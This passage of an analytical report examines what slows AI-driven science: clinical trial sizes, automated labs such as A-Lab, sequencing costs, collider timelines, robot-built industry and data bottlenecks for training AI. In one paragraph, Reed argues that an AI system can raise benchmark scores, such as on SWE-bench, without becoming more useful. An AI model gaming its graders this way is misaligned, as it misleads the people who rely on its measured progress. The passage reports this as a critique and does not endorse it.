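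However, a regulator could accept a smaller trial if it were willing to use that confidence as evidence. Suppose the regulator wanted to be 99% sure that a drug works, and used the success rate of similar drugs as its starting probability. By Bayes' rule, a drug with an 83.7% chance of success would need about 30% fewer outcomes than one with a 57.8% chance. The FDA issued draft guidance on such methods in January 2026.

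Teslo doubts that AI can predict results with near certainty without far more data from people, because most current systems learn mainly from laboratory experiments and animals. She therefore wants many more small, early trials, which are quick to finish and show how a drug behaves in the body. If the resulting data made predictions much better, later trials could shrink, so her proposal could help bring about what Amodei expects.

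Trials also need to be large because people respond differently to the same treatment. In the RECOVERY trial, dexamethasone reduced deaths from 41.4% to 29.3% among patients on ventilators. Among those who needed no oxygen, 17.8% died with the drug and 14.0% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. A smaller trial of only ventilated patients would have produced a clear result sooner, but no evidence that other patients might not benefit. As a rule, detecting a difference in a treatment's effect between two equal-sized groups in a trial takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

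The number of people needed to detect a rare side effect does not fall when a drug works well. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 10,000, investigators need to treat about 30,000 people. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine* (2020) puts the chance at just over 83% for the roughly 19,000 people in the vaccine group with a median of two months' follow-up. One case would not prove that the vaccine had caused it. The FDA noted four cases of Bell's palsy, a paralysis of the face, in the vaccine group and none in the placebo group. If the vaccine had no effect on the condition, all four cases would fall in the same group one time in eight. In 2021, after millions of vaccinations, doctors found that the vaccine could in rare cases inflame the heart, mostly in young men.

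Adding participants to a trial can reveal rare side effects but not late ones. Doctors once gave pregnant women the hormone DES to prevent miscarriage, and some of the women's daughters developed a rare cancer about 15 to 20 years later. Someone who understood the body well enough might have predicted this, but a short trial of any size would have missed it.

Regulators can let people use a drug while the search for late effects continues, but this makes the search harder. Pfizer and BioNTech had planned to compare the vaccine and placebo groups in their COVID-19 trial for two years. Once the vaccine proved highly effective, they could not ethically withhold it from the placebo group for that long. As *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* points out, vaccinating those participants made a long-term blinded comparison impossible.

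## Automated laboratories

A trial can't finish until enough people have enrolled and fallen ill, but many laboratory experiments are delayed more by waiting for someone to weigh, mix, carry or measure something. In the protein project, incubation took less than 3% of each round. Machines can do much of the remaining work.

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, machines carry them out, and the results determine what the laboratory does next. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) therefore excludes robots that only work through a fixed list. King helped to build two early examples, Adam and Eve. Adam chose experiments to distinguish between hypotheses about yeast genes, ran them, and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way. Eve, its successor, tested possible drugs and used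 each batch of results to choose the next compounds.

### How the loop works

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic compounds by heating mixtures of powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. Researchers give A-Lab a list of compounds that calculations predict to be stable. For each one, a model trained on recipes from about 24,000 publications uses similar compounds to propose up to five sets of ingredients. Another model proposes a heating temperature.

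A machine then weighs the powders, mixes them with ethanol for nine minutes and puts the slurry into a crucible to dry. A robot arm loads up to eight crucibles into one of four furnaces. After the crucibles cool, other machines grind each sample and place it in an X-ray diffractometer. A crystal scatters X-rays in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged, so software can estimate what the sample contains by comparing its pattern with those of known and predicted compounds. If the target makes up half of the sample or less, another program uses the result to choose new ingredients.

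The software speeds up decisions and can reduce the number of rounds, the robot arms speed up preparation, and the automatic X-ray analysis speeds up reading the results. None of them makes the powders react faster. For a synthesis at 900 °C, A-Lab heats the samples slowly to 300 °C over about 2 hours 20 minutes, raises them to 900 °C over another 40 minutes, and holds them there for four hours. The samples therefore spend seven hours in the furnace before cooling starts, while an X-ray scan takes eight minutes. A-Lab tested about 21 recipes a day, so the scans took less than three hours a day, and a faster diffractometer would hardly have helped.

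The program avoided some tests by recording which pairs of powders had reacted and what they had formed. If a new recipe produced the same intermediate compounds as one that had already failed, A-Lab did not try the new recipe at higher temperatures. This reduced the number of recipes to consider by up to 80%.

### Measured speed-ups

Hebenstreit and colleagues collected speed-up factors from published work on laboratory automation. They vary widely, partly because the studies measured different things.

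| Task | Earlier method | Automated or new method | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making 20 related compounds | 120 hours | 72 hours | 1.7 |
| Engineering a protein | 6 to 12 months | 6 months | 1 to 2 |
| Heating a material to fuse its powder | 2 to 6 hours | 10 minutes | 12 to 36 |
| Picking bacterial colonies | under 100 an hour, from the stated factor | 2,000 an hour | over 20 |
| Running 688 chemical experiments | 344 days, at half a day each | 8 days | 43 |

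Benjamin Burger and colleagues at the University of Liverpool ran the 688 experiments with a mobile robot, which they described in 2020. It tested mixtures that use light to make hydrogen from water, 16 at a time. The experiments therefore made up 43 batches, and the robot finished one about every 4.5 hours. If "half a day" means four working hours, the robot took slightly longer over a batch than a chemist would over a single experiment. Its advantage came from handling 16 samples at once and working 24 hours a day instead of eight:

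16 × 3 × 0.9 ≈ 43

A chemist can run samples in parallel too. If she could handle 16 in the same half day, she would finish in about 22 working days, and the robot would be less than three times as fast. She probably couldn't manage that many without some equipment, so a fair estimate of the robot's speedup is probably between 3 and 43 times. Hebenstreit and colleagues report an estimate of about 10 times compared with partly automated methods. They also warn against using one person doing experiments one at a time as the baseline.

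An even larger figure for the same robot, a factor of 1,000, measures the saving in labour. By this estimate, 1,000 experiments would take a researcher 500 days by hand but only half a day of her time with the robot. She would still wait nearly 12 days for the results if the robot worked at the pace of the 688 experiments.

The published factor may be too low for the 20 compounds. If the 120 hours are working hours, a chemist would need three weeks, while a robot running day and night would need three days, so the robot would be seven times as fast in calendar time.

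The six months spent on the protein engineering project included shipping delays. The researchers thought that better planning could reduce the total to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks, so most of the wait was outside the experiments themselves. The shorter heating time, by contrast, reduces the time the process itself takes, which robots usually leave unchanged.

Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a forecast that predicts a gain of 2× from robotics, 2–3× from continuous operation, 5–20× from better choice of experiments, and up to 100× from making the process itself faster or smaller. On these estimates, a laboratory that only replaced manual work with robots would miss most of the possible gain.

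Faster data collection also doesn't speed up the rest of a project by the same amount. One company runs a cloud laboratory, which customers control remotely through software. It claims to produce publishable data 90 times faster, in 24 hours instead of three months, but by its own figures its customers publish only about twice as fast, after one year instead of two.

### What A-Lab made

In November 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The paper's original title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, presented the compounds as new. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues concluded that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds that A-Lab's software had misidentified.

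It is easy to mistake a known compound for a new one when it contains two similar metals. The metals occupy separate positions in an ordered crystal but are randomly distributed over the same positions in a disordered one. Databases of calculated compounds generally list only ordered versions, because the standard calculations can't represent a position that is half one metal and half another. The ordered version of a known disordered compound can therefore appear in a database as a new prediction. A robot that tries to make the predicted compound may produce the known one instead, and their X-ray patterns can be similar enough for the software to report a success.

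Szymanski and colleagues replied in an *Author Correction* (2026) that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also removed one target that they had mistakenly included in the training data, and reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand. This confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes and left four inconclusive. The corrected result is 36 successes from 57 targets.

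The A-Lab correction still counts a disordered version of a target as a success, so it does not refute the criticism about novelty. It does show that A-Lab could often make a compound from a calculated structure without anyone giving its software a recipe for that compound, though many samples also contained large amounts of other compounds. If Leeman and colleagues are right, at most about 14 of the original 41 compounds could have been new to science.

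Running experiments faster would not have resolved the four inconclusive cases, because the X-ray patterns fitted both the target and other known compounds. Szymanski and colleagues suggest adding other techniques, such as electron microscopy. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a survey of robotic research, recommends that every study state whether it reports a design, a material that has been made, a measured property or a confirmed claim. A-Lab ran 353 experiments in 17 days, but more than two years passed before its team published a corrected count of the materials it had made.

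A-Lab also relied heavily on earlier research. Recipes based on the literature produced 30 of the 36 confirmed compounds, and the program that learned from failures added the other six. Slow reactions prevented A-Lab from making 11 of the 17 targets it missed. The researchers obtained two more targets by regrinding some samples by hand and heating them to higher temperatures. A-Lab's four-hour heating period let it test more recipes, but made the products less pure and probably reduced the number of successes.

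### A language model in charge of a cloud laboratory

Smith and colleagues report that the best mixture from the protein project, in which GPT-5 chose the experiments, made a green fluorescent test protein for $422 a gram. The previous record, which they took from another group's published figures, was $698. The new mixture also yielded 27% more protein per litre.

Staff, not robots, made the measurement behind the $422 figure. The robots had tested mixtures in tiny wells, where the reaction gets less oxygen, and staff then tested the most promising ones by hand in small tubes. The winning mixture yielded 3.04 grams per litre in the tubes but only 0.29 in the smallest wells. That was the lowest yield of the six finalists in those wells, and the mixture with the highest yield there came fifth in the tubes. Some of the well readings were very noisy, but the fast test was still clearly an imperfect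 substitute for the slower one, and a laboratory that relied on it alone could have picked the wrong mixture.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5, because several things changed at once. Before the fourth round, the staff gave it internet access, tools for analysing data and a paper describing the previous record. They also improved the DNA and the cell extract that make the protein. Results then improved sharply. Smith and colleagues believe that the project could not have reached this scale and speed without a laboratory directed by a language model, but they report no comparison with the same robots directed by people or a simpler program.

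GPT-5 made few serious mistakes that reached the robots. Software checked each design first, and the team generated twice as many designs as it needed because some failed. Of the 480 plates, two had fundamental flaws. In one, a unit conversion error left every well with only glucose and ribose, so no protein formed.

People still did much of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the robots, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and tested by hand how well the machines dispensed them. They also made the cell extract by growing bacteria overnight, fermenting them, washing them three times, breaking them open and spinning out the debris. Even so, Smith and colleagues write that ingredients and disposable equipment, not staff, account for most of the cost of experiments in such laboratories.

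The laboratory became faster with practice, taking about half as long to run 238 plates in the last three rounds as it had to run 242 in the first three. It is less clear whether the results carry over to other proteins. When the team used one of the best mixtures to make 12 other proteins, a standard test detected six and a more sensitive test detected nine. OpenAI lists the focus on one protein and the need for human oversight among the project's limitations.

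Governments and investors are paying for more laboratories of this kind. In September 2025 the start-up Periodic Labs announced $300 million in funding. Its founders include Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who co-wrote the A-Lab paper. In November a US executive order launched the Genesis Mission and required the Department of Energy to review which of its laboratories could run experiments under AI direction. In December Google DeepMind said it would open an automated materials laboratory in Britain in 2026. These laboratories will increase throughput, but shortening each round of experiments depends on automating the steps that people still do.

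### What still slows them down

Automated synthesis has not yet considerably changed the overall rate at which chemists discover and make materials, according to *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026). Computers already predict new materials orders of magnitude faster than laboratories make them. Tomašev and colleagues expect the backlog to shift to laboratory experiments as ideas become easier to generate.

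One reason is that preparing samples is hard to automate. Powders differ in density, hardness and how easily they flow, so a machine that dispenses one well may clog with another. Liquids are easier to dispense but still cause problems. The inconsistent readings in the protein project's first round seem to have come partly from ingredients that came out of solution or were too concentrated for the machines to dispense accurately. Published recipes often leave out details that affect whether a synthesis works, and sometimes nobody knows which details matter.

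Unusual materials are harder still. A-Lab's researchers excluded toxic, radioactive and very rare elements, along with sulfides and other materials that are difficult to handle. These and other exclusions left 432 candidates. Because A-Lab works in open air, the researchers kept only the 146 that calculations predicted would be stable there, then chose 57 for which they could easily get ingredients. A-Lab's success rate therefore applies only to compounds that suited its robots, a group that leaves out many interesting materials.

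Breakdowns matter because much of an automated laboratory's advantage comes from running day and night. Over a year and a half, about 3.9% of operations at A-Lab's stations led to a hardware problem. If each of the three stations had that rate, about 11% of samples would be affected, or two or three a day at A-Lab's pace. Staff can usually fix one station while the others keep running, but someone has to be there. They also refill the powders and clean the sample holders by hand.

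Shortages of supplies can delay even a laboratory that never breaks down. Most of the enzymes that GPT-5 suggested for the protein project were not for sale. Tomašev and colleagues point to rare earth elements such as neodymium, whose production is concentrated in a few places and vulnerable to political disputes. Robots that use up material faster make such shortages worse.

Perhaps the hardest problem is variety, because each new kind of experiment needs its own preparation before the robots can start. Smith and colleagues deliberately confined GPT-5 to filling wells on one type of plate, using procedures that people had already written and tested. Researchers who use cloud laboratories report that it is hard to fix problems remotely and to change direction as often as exploratory work requires.

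That preparation saves time only if the laboratory repeats the experiment enough times. Suppose a robot takes 60 days to set up and then runs 86 experiments a day, as the Liverpool robot did, while a chemist working by hand runs two a day. For 1,000 experiments, the robot needs 72 days, including setup, and the chemist needs 500. For 100, the chemist finishes in 50 days, before the robot is ready. An AI that could write and test its own procedures might cut the setup to a few days. But if the experiment needed a new kind of gripper or dispenser, someone would still have to build it.

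## Building instruments and the industry behind them

Sometimes an experiment needs an instrument that does not exist yet, and the time it takes to build one varies widely. A DNA sequencing machine can now do the work of millions of machines from twenty years ago. But physicists planning Europe's next large collider do not expect it to produce data before the late 2040s.

### The Human Genome Project

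In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the three billion letters of human DNA, as an example of intelligent people finding and removing bottlenecks. They write that the project was expected to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but finished two years early and $300 million under budget.

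The Human Genome Project was originally planned to cost about $3 billion and finish by the end of 2005, according to *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), a statement from NHGRI, the US agency that helped lead the work. The project ended in April 2003 and cost $2.7 billion. Both amounts are in 1991 dollars.

Before the official budget was set, scientists at a 1985 workshop expected to spend about $100 million over 10 to 20 years sequencing the human genome, according to Wetterstrand and LoTempio in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*. The final cost was 10% below the official budget but about 27 times the workshop estimate. The finished sequence had nearly 400 gaps that no machine of the time could read reliably. Scientists published the first essentially gapless human genome in 2022, using machines that read much longer stretches of DNA.

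Yudkowsky and Soares add that most of the genome was mapped in the final two years, which doesn't fit NHGRI's dates. A draft from June 2000, nearly three years before the project ended, already covered 90% of the part that contains genes, though with about 150,000 gaps. Their broader point still holds, because the teams produced most of that draft in about 15 months, after installing faster machines. When capacity doubles every year, a project does about as much work each year as in all the earlier years combined, so a project that is 1% done may be only seven years from the end.

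### Reading billions of fragments at once

The machines that finished the genome read DNA in hair-thin tubes called capillaries. A typical machine had 96 of them, and each read a fragment of 500 to 600 letters in an hour or two.

Their successors hold millions or billions of fragments on a flat surface. In the most common design, chemicals wash over the surface and add one glowing letter to a growing copy of each fragment. A camera photographs the whole surface, software identifies each letter from the colour of its spot, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle takes several minutes, so reading 150 letters takes most of a day. Each fragment takes longer to read than it did on the earlier machines, but the newer ones read far more fragments at once.

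Ultima Genomics (2026), which makes sequencing machines, claims that its largest can sequence 60,000 human genomes a year, reading each letter 30 times on average. That is about 600 billion letters an hour, compared with roughly 50,000 for a capillary machine.

NHGRI has tracked what its sequencing centres spend:

| Date | Cost per human genome | Average time for the cost to halve since the previous date |
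|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95.3 million | |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million | 20 months |
| October 2009 | $70,333 | 3.6 months |
| May 2022 | $562 | 22 months |

The centres' figures are based on the new machines from January 2008 onwards. Over the two years to October 2009, the cost of a million raw letters fell about 500-fold, from $397 to $0.78, but the cost of a genome fell only about 100-fold. The new machines read shorter fragments, so analysts needed to cover the genome 30 times instead of six. They also needed the sequence from the slower Human Genome Project to work out where the fragments belonged.

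NHGRI's *Cost Categories* explains that these costs include staff, chemicals and machines, but leave out most of the analysis. Commercial prices are hard to compare for the same reason. Ultima Genomics announced a $60 genome in October 2026, together with new chemicals for its machines, and the price probably covers little besides the chemicals. *Leadership perspectives* (2025), from the market leader Illumina, gives a price of around $200. Illumina charges $395 for a more complete genome, including chemicals and analysis (Illumina, 2026).

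Low prices also depend on keeping the machine busy. Ultima Genomics sells machines starting at $850,000. A machine that lasts three years adds about $9 to the cost of each genome if it sequences 30,000 a year, but over $900 if it sequences 300 a year.

Sixty thousand genomes a year is an average of one every nine minutes, but a patient waits much longer than that for a result. In 2022, doctors at Stanford University announced a record for the fastest sequencing of a human genome, at just over five hours.

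### From approval to first data

Engineers could speed up sequencing by processing many DNA fragments at once on a chip, because the fragments are tiny and all need the same treatment. They cannot do the same with particle colliders. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, took 15 years from approval to its first collisions.

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, a telescope that photographs the southern sky every few nights, took about 11 years from the start of US construction funding to its first public images. CERN's proposed successor to the LHC, a 91-kilometre ring called the FCC-ee, would take about 19 years under the schedule in *Comparative evaluation of future collider options* (2025).

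| Stage | LHC | Rubin Observatory | FCC-ee (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design before approval | 1984–1994 | about 2000–2014 | 2014–2028 |
| Funding and permits | 1994–1996 | private money from 2008, public from 2014 | permits 2026–2031 |
| Civil works | 1998–2003 | from 2015 | 2033–2041 |
| Manufacture and installation | about 2000–2008 | 2008–2025 | installation 2039–2045 |
| Commissioning | 2008–2009 | 2024–2025 | 2042–2047 |

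The stages overlap. Private donors paid for Rubin's main mirror, so its builders were able to cast it in 2008, six years before the public construction money arrived.

Funding delayed the LHC even after its design was well advanced. Luciano Maiani, a former head of CERN, recalls in *The LHC Timeline* (2017) that Germany was resisting the project in 1994. The laboratory's managers proposed a cheaper version with a third of the magnets missing. CERN's governing council approved it that December and gave the managers two years to find outside money for the missing magnets.

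The LHC reused the tunnel of an earlier collider, but its detectors needed new caverns, which took five years to dig, according to CERN's *LHC Milestones*. *Physics Goals of the Next Century @ CERN* describes how workers had trouble stopping underground water from flowing into one of the pits. The project's leader recalls in a CERN article that four suppliers went bankrupt during construction.

Protons first circled the Large Hadron Collider on 10 September 2008. Days later, a badly soldered electrical connection overheated and damaged part of the ring. Workers removed 53 magnets, and the collider restarted in November 2009 after $40 million of repairs, according to Swissinfo's *Large Hadron Collider blows out ten candles*.

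The FCC-ee is not yet fully funded. CERN's council chose it as the preferred next project in May 2026 and expects to make a final decision in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Un anillo para descifrar el cosmos*, which puts the cost at about 15 billion Swiss francs. CERN's budget would cover only half. Even with likely contributions from elsewhere, the project would be 2 to 3 billion euros short, according to NewsNowGR's *Πράσινο φως του CERN για τον αντικαταστάτη του Μεγάλου Επιταχυντή Αδρονίων (LHC)*.

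### What more intelligence could shorten

Better designers could shorten the years before approval, but they would still need to build and test prototypes. They might also find a cheaper design, which would be easier to fund. About half of the FCC-ee's construction cost is for the tunnel, according to Superinteressante's *Comitê oficializa planos de construir o maior acelerador de partículas do mundo*, so a cheaper way to dig would save a lot of money. But CERN would still have to drill test holes to find where the ground is wet, because even a superintelligence could not calculate that.

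More equipment can speed up digging. If a boring machine advances 15 metres a day, eight machines need just over two years to bore 91 kilometres, and sixteen need about one. The schedule allows eight years because workers must also dig shafts, build caverns and line the tunnel.

Speeding up only one stage of a project may not finish it any sooner. *A Large Hadron Electron Collider at CERN* (2012), a design report for a particle collider, estimates six years for civil works and installation, six to eight for the magnets, and eight to ten for the equipment that accelerates the particles. If all this work ran in parallel, the accelerating equipment would determine the finish date. The same report notes that factories could have made magnets for the LHC's transfer lines faster, but CERN did not need them sooner and could test only a limited number.

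Better reasoning might have saved the most time on the LHC during commissioning. If engineers had found the bad connection before September 2008, they could have avoided most of the 14-month delay. For the FCC-ee, eliminating the five years between approval and digging would cut the total from about 19 years to 14. Halving the length of the remaining stages would cut it to seven.

A cleverer designer might avoid building such a large machine. In 2024 physicists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used a laser to accelerate electrons to about 10 billion electronvolts over 30 centimetres, at least a hundred times shorter than a conventional accelerator would need. Nobody yet knows how to chain enough of these short accelerators together and keep the beam dense enough for a collider.

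Designers can also make an instrument more adaptable. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that engineers give space probes general-purpose equipment so scientists can try a new idea without launching another spacecraft.

### Collisions that nobody keeps

At the LHC, better computing can increase the amount of useful data without more collisions. Each crossing of proton bunches produces around 60 collisions, and a full record of each crossing takes roughly 1.5 megabytes. With 40 million crossings a second, saving them all would produce 60 terabytes of data a second, so a system called a trigger selects which to keep.

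During the run that ended in 2026, fast electronics in each of the two largest detectors, ATLAS and CMS, selected about 100,000 crossings a second, deciding on each within a few millionths of a second. Software then examined these more carefully and kept full records of roughly 3,000 a second. More than 99.99% of crossings were discarded. Most of those contained only familiar processes, but some would have been useful.

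Suppose the trigger catches 40% of the occurrences of a certain rare decay. A perfect trigger would catch 2.5 times as many, the same gain as running the collider 2.5 times as long. The gain would begin as soon as the new trigger worked, but it could never exceed a factor of 2.5 without more collisions. A trigger also needs some description of what is worth keeping, so it may miss events nobody expected.

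Physicists have already made some of these gains. LHCb, a smaller experiment, dropped its electronic first stage for the run that began in 2022 and now examines every crossing with software running on graphics processors. CMS saves short summaries of many crossings that it has no room to record in full. ATLAS and CMS plan to keep full records of up to about 10,000 crossings a second after upgrades, starting around 2030.

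### Robots that build robots

Once engineers have a working design, industry can make copies. If robots could build factories and more robots, the supply of instruments might grow exponentially. When a stock of machines doubles every T years, the time it takes to grow by a factor of K is

t = T · log₂ K

A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings. That would take 30 years if each doubling took three years, and ten years if each took one. The doubling time is

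T ≈ 0.69/(s·r)

where r is the value of new equipment that the machines can make in a year, after replacing what wears out, divided by the value of the machines themselves. The share of this new equipment that goes into further growth is s. If a factory complex worth $100 million can make $80 million of new equipment a year, r is 0.8. When all the new equipment goes into growth, the complex doubles in about 10 months. When half does, it takes about 21.

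Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow. He assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost, and can therefore also control robots. Using US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017, he calculates that such an economy could double its output about once a year. With construction delays included, doubling would still take well under two years.

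He argues that today's economy grows much more slowly because it can't manufacture workers, so extra factories would stand empty. A $30,000 robot that works day and night in place of a person paid $30 an hour could pay for itself in six weeks. But doubling the economy takes longer than paying off a robot, because the robots also have to build power stations, machine tools and chip factories.

Growth would also be slower at first. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years, then double again in another two. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot production now doubles about every three years on average and cannot grow much faster until new factories open. The supply of precision gearboxes currently limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times present output.

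### Objections to rapid growth

Critics can question the premise, since Binder himself writes that current AI systems are not close to doing all human cognitive work. He also considers the case where people still have to do one task in 20. Workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task, so production could grow about 20-fold before it needed more people. This seems reasonable if the remaining task is simple, but less so if it takes years of training.

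Material shortages seem unlikely to stop growth soon. Mining makes up about 1% of output, so even a large rise in mineral prices would have a small effect. Oil would run short, and an economy that used solar, batteries and nuclear power instead would double in closer to two years. But even if materials are plentiful on average, one that a particular instrument needs can be in short supply.

Energy and land set firmer limits. People use about 20 trillion watts of power. Supplying all of it with solar farms that average 10 watts per square metre would take about 2 million square kilometres, or 1.3% of the Earth's land. If energy use doubled six times, the farms would cover 86%. More efficient industry, nuclear power or solar panels in space could postpone this limit, but annual doubling could not continue for many decades on Earth. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, an interview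 with Binder, also lists thermodynamic limits among its topics.

Measurement could still grow a great deal before then. Instruments are a tiny part of industrial output, so a thousandfold increase in microscopes would not require a thousandfold increase in everything else.

Permits could delay growth in any one place. Binder accepts that regulation would slow growth, but expects the factories to move to places that allow them. That argument works better for robot factories than for a collider that several governments must fund and that must run under particular towns.

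The largest instruments benefit least from exponential growth because there is usually only one of each. Robots could make the FCC-ee's thousands of magnets on many production lines at once, but building a second tunnel would not finish the first one sooner. The collider's builders would also discover some faults only when they switched on the whole machine.

Even when factories can copy an instrument easily, building more of them lets more experiments run at once but does not make a slow experiment finish sooner. Suppose a project needs five rounds of 200 experiments, each experiment occupies a test station for a year, and each round depends on the results of the one before. With 200 stations the project takes five years, and adding more stations would not shorten it.

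| Test stations | Time to finish |
|---|---|
| 10, with no growth | 100 years |
| 10 at first, doubling every year | 9 years |
| At least 200 from the start | 5 years |

If the number of stations doubles every year, the first round takes five years because there are too few stations to run it all at once. By the sixth year there are 320, which is enough, so each of the other four rounds takes one year.

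## Real-world data for training AI systems

Binder's forecast of fast-multiplying factories assumes that AI systems can control robots as well as people control their own hands. Today they can't, and a system without practical skills would struggle to run even an experiment it had designed perfectly. It may first have to learn from records of people or robots at work, which also take time to gather. Unlike the results of a scientific experiment, these records usually show work that somebody already knows how to do.

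### The case for a bottleneck

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts the common forecast that once AI systems take over AI research and each generation builds a better successor, the result will soon outperform people at everything else. He argues that people and machines mostly get good at what they practise, and that AI companies lack the data for most kinds of practice. Programs are text, so a system can learn programming from the actual work, but for most other jobs the internet has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to learning chess from commentary instead of games. Better sample efficiency, meaning more learning from the same amount of data, would not help where the relevant data do not exist.

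An isolated system could invent its own practice tasks, but it would also have to judge its own success. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed's example is SWE-bench, a set of programming problems from real projects whose maintainers would reject almost half of the AI solutions that automatic graders accept. A system could therefore keep raising its scores without becoming much more useful. He argues that simulated customers would not solve this, because nobody knows what millions of real customers want until they choose. He concludes that superintelligence in most fields will have to wait until companies put AI to work throughout the economy, though he admits that some of this is a guess.

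*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, adds that much of the necessary experience is tacit, so skilled people can't fully put it into words. Reed told the site that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, narrated the job and answered the AI's questions, developers would need months of recordings before they could begin, and their first attempt would fail. The sceptics' main precedent is self-driving cars, which have taken decades to develop, partly because safety limits how fast developers can try new versions on real roads. The program AlphaZero, by contrast, mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself.

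### A learner that needs fewer examples

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that the sceptics assume AI will keep learning as inefficiently as it does today. Forethought expects automated researchers to improve AI software faster and faster inside data centres, and eventually to find a method that learns from as few examples as a person does, as when a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours.

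In considering whether a method developed on digital tasks would work on physical ones, Forethought distinguishes a trained network from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but AlphaZero's training method worked for both games. Similarly, human brains evolved among hunters on the savanna and can learn string theory. The distinction is sound, and it weakens Reed's argument considerably. But a method that transfers to a new field still needs data from that field. AlphaZero had to play millions of games of Go, which was quick only because a computer can simulate the game exactly.

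Forethought thinks people could quickly gather data on how they do their jobs. It says that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, AI would have 300 years of experience. The exact figure is about 333 working years (1,000 × 4/12), or roughly 690,000 hours at 40 hours a week. The US government's list of occupations has 867 entries, so covering them all would take about 870,000 people. At $5,000 each, that would cost $4.3 billion. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, according to Transformer, so the price would not rule it out. Skills specific to one role would take longer, because the data would have to come from the one person who has them.

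Forethought concedes that, in the earlier stages, a shortage of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research itself, because few records show how a good researcher decides what to try. Once AI systems invent new techniques, they will also have to learn them without the millions of human-written explanations that existed for the old ones. And when their work is better than the best people's, nobody will be able to give them better examples. Forethought would be surprised if the last two problems more than doubled the length of the software explosion.

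It also argues that such delays would not stop progress from accelerating. If successive steps would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each is still half as long as the one before. This holds for delays proportional to the length of the step. If every step instead needed an extra four months for new recordings, the steps would take 16, 10 and 7 months, and no later step could take less than four. Forethought does not expect a fixed delay like this in AI research, which happens mostly on computers. A fixed delay is more likely if Reed is right that progress in other skills needs repeated tests in the real world.

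### Is sample efficiency improving?

People learn language from far fewer words than AI systems do. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) notes that a 13-year-old may have encountered about 100 million words, while Meta's language model Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. At three quarters of a word per token, that is over 100,000 times as many words. The comparison somewhat overstates the model's inefficiency, because the child also learned by seeing and touching things, and the model can supply many more facts. Still, *Baby Scale* (2026) found that models trained on transcripts of what small children heard learned grammar acceptably but did worse on meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on synthetic text.

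Researchers can already reduce the need for data by using more computation. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained larger models repeatedly on the same text, constrained them so that they did not simply memorise it, and combined the predictions of several. They estimate that this method would match their baseline with about a fifth of the data. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) claims a tenfold saving, also with a group of models. If a tenfold saving carried over to the largest models, they would still need more than 10,000 times as much data as a child.

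AI systems that do this research themselves have made smaller gains so far. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated research system that looked for better ways to train language models on only 10 million words. It built a model that scored 42.02 on a set of nine measures, then used what it had learned to raise the score to 42.25. The best model built by others scored 41.80. The leading models still scored close to chance on questions about everyday physical actions. In a related test, Prime Intellect let AI agents do about 10,000 training runs to find a faster way to reach a fixed level of accuracy. The agents cut the number of training steps from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930, or by 2%.

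Reed suspects that most past progress came from better data rather than better algorithms. Forethought agrees this is plausible and is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match people. It is more hopeful about systems that learn a new task from a few examples while they work, without retraining. Robots have recently begun to do this with very simple tasks.

### What robots learn from more data

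Until recently, engineers mostly taught robots by steering them through a task many times, which is slow and expensive. Several groups now begin with recordings of people. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that the robotics company Generalist had collected 270,000 hours of hand movements by November 2025 and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. By April 2026, the company had over half a million hours, mostly or entirely from devices that people wore as they worked. About 250 people working full time could produce 10,000 hours a week, so Forethought's 1,000 people could collect more in four months than Generalist had by April 2026.

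In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested how much models benefit from more hours of video. They trained models on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours, mostly from cameras on people's heads, and then gave each model a small number of robot demonstrations of each test task. The tasks included rolling up a shirt, unscrewing a bottle cap and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, by Dyna Robotics, reports a similar comparison with up to a million hours. The two groups used different tasks and robots, so only the trend within each column is informative.

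| Hours of human video | EgoScale: average task score | DYNA-2: average score on 14 tasks |
|---|---|---|
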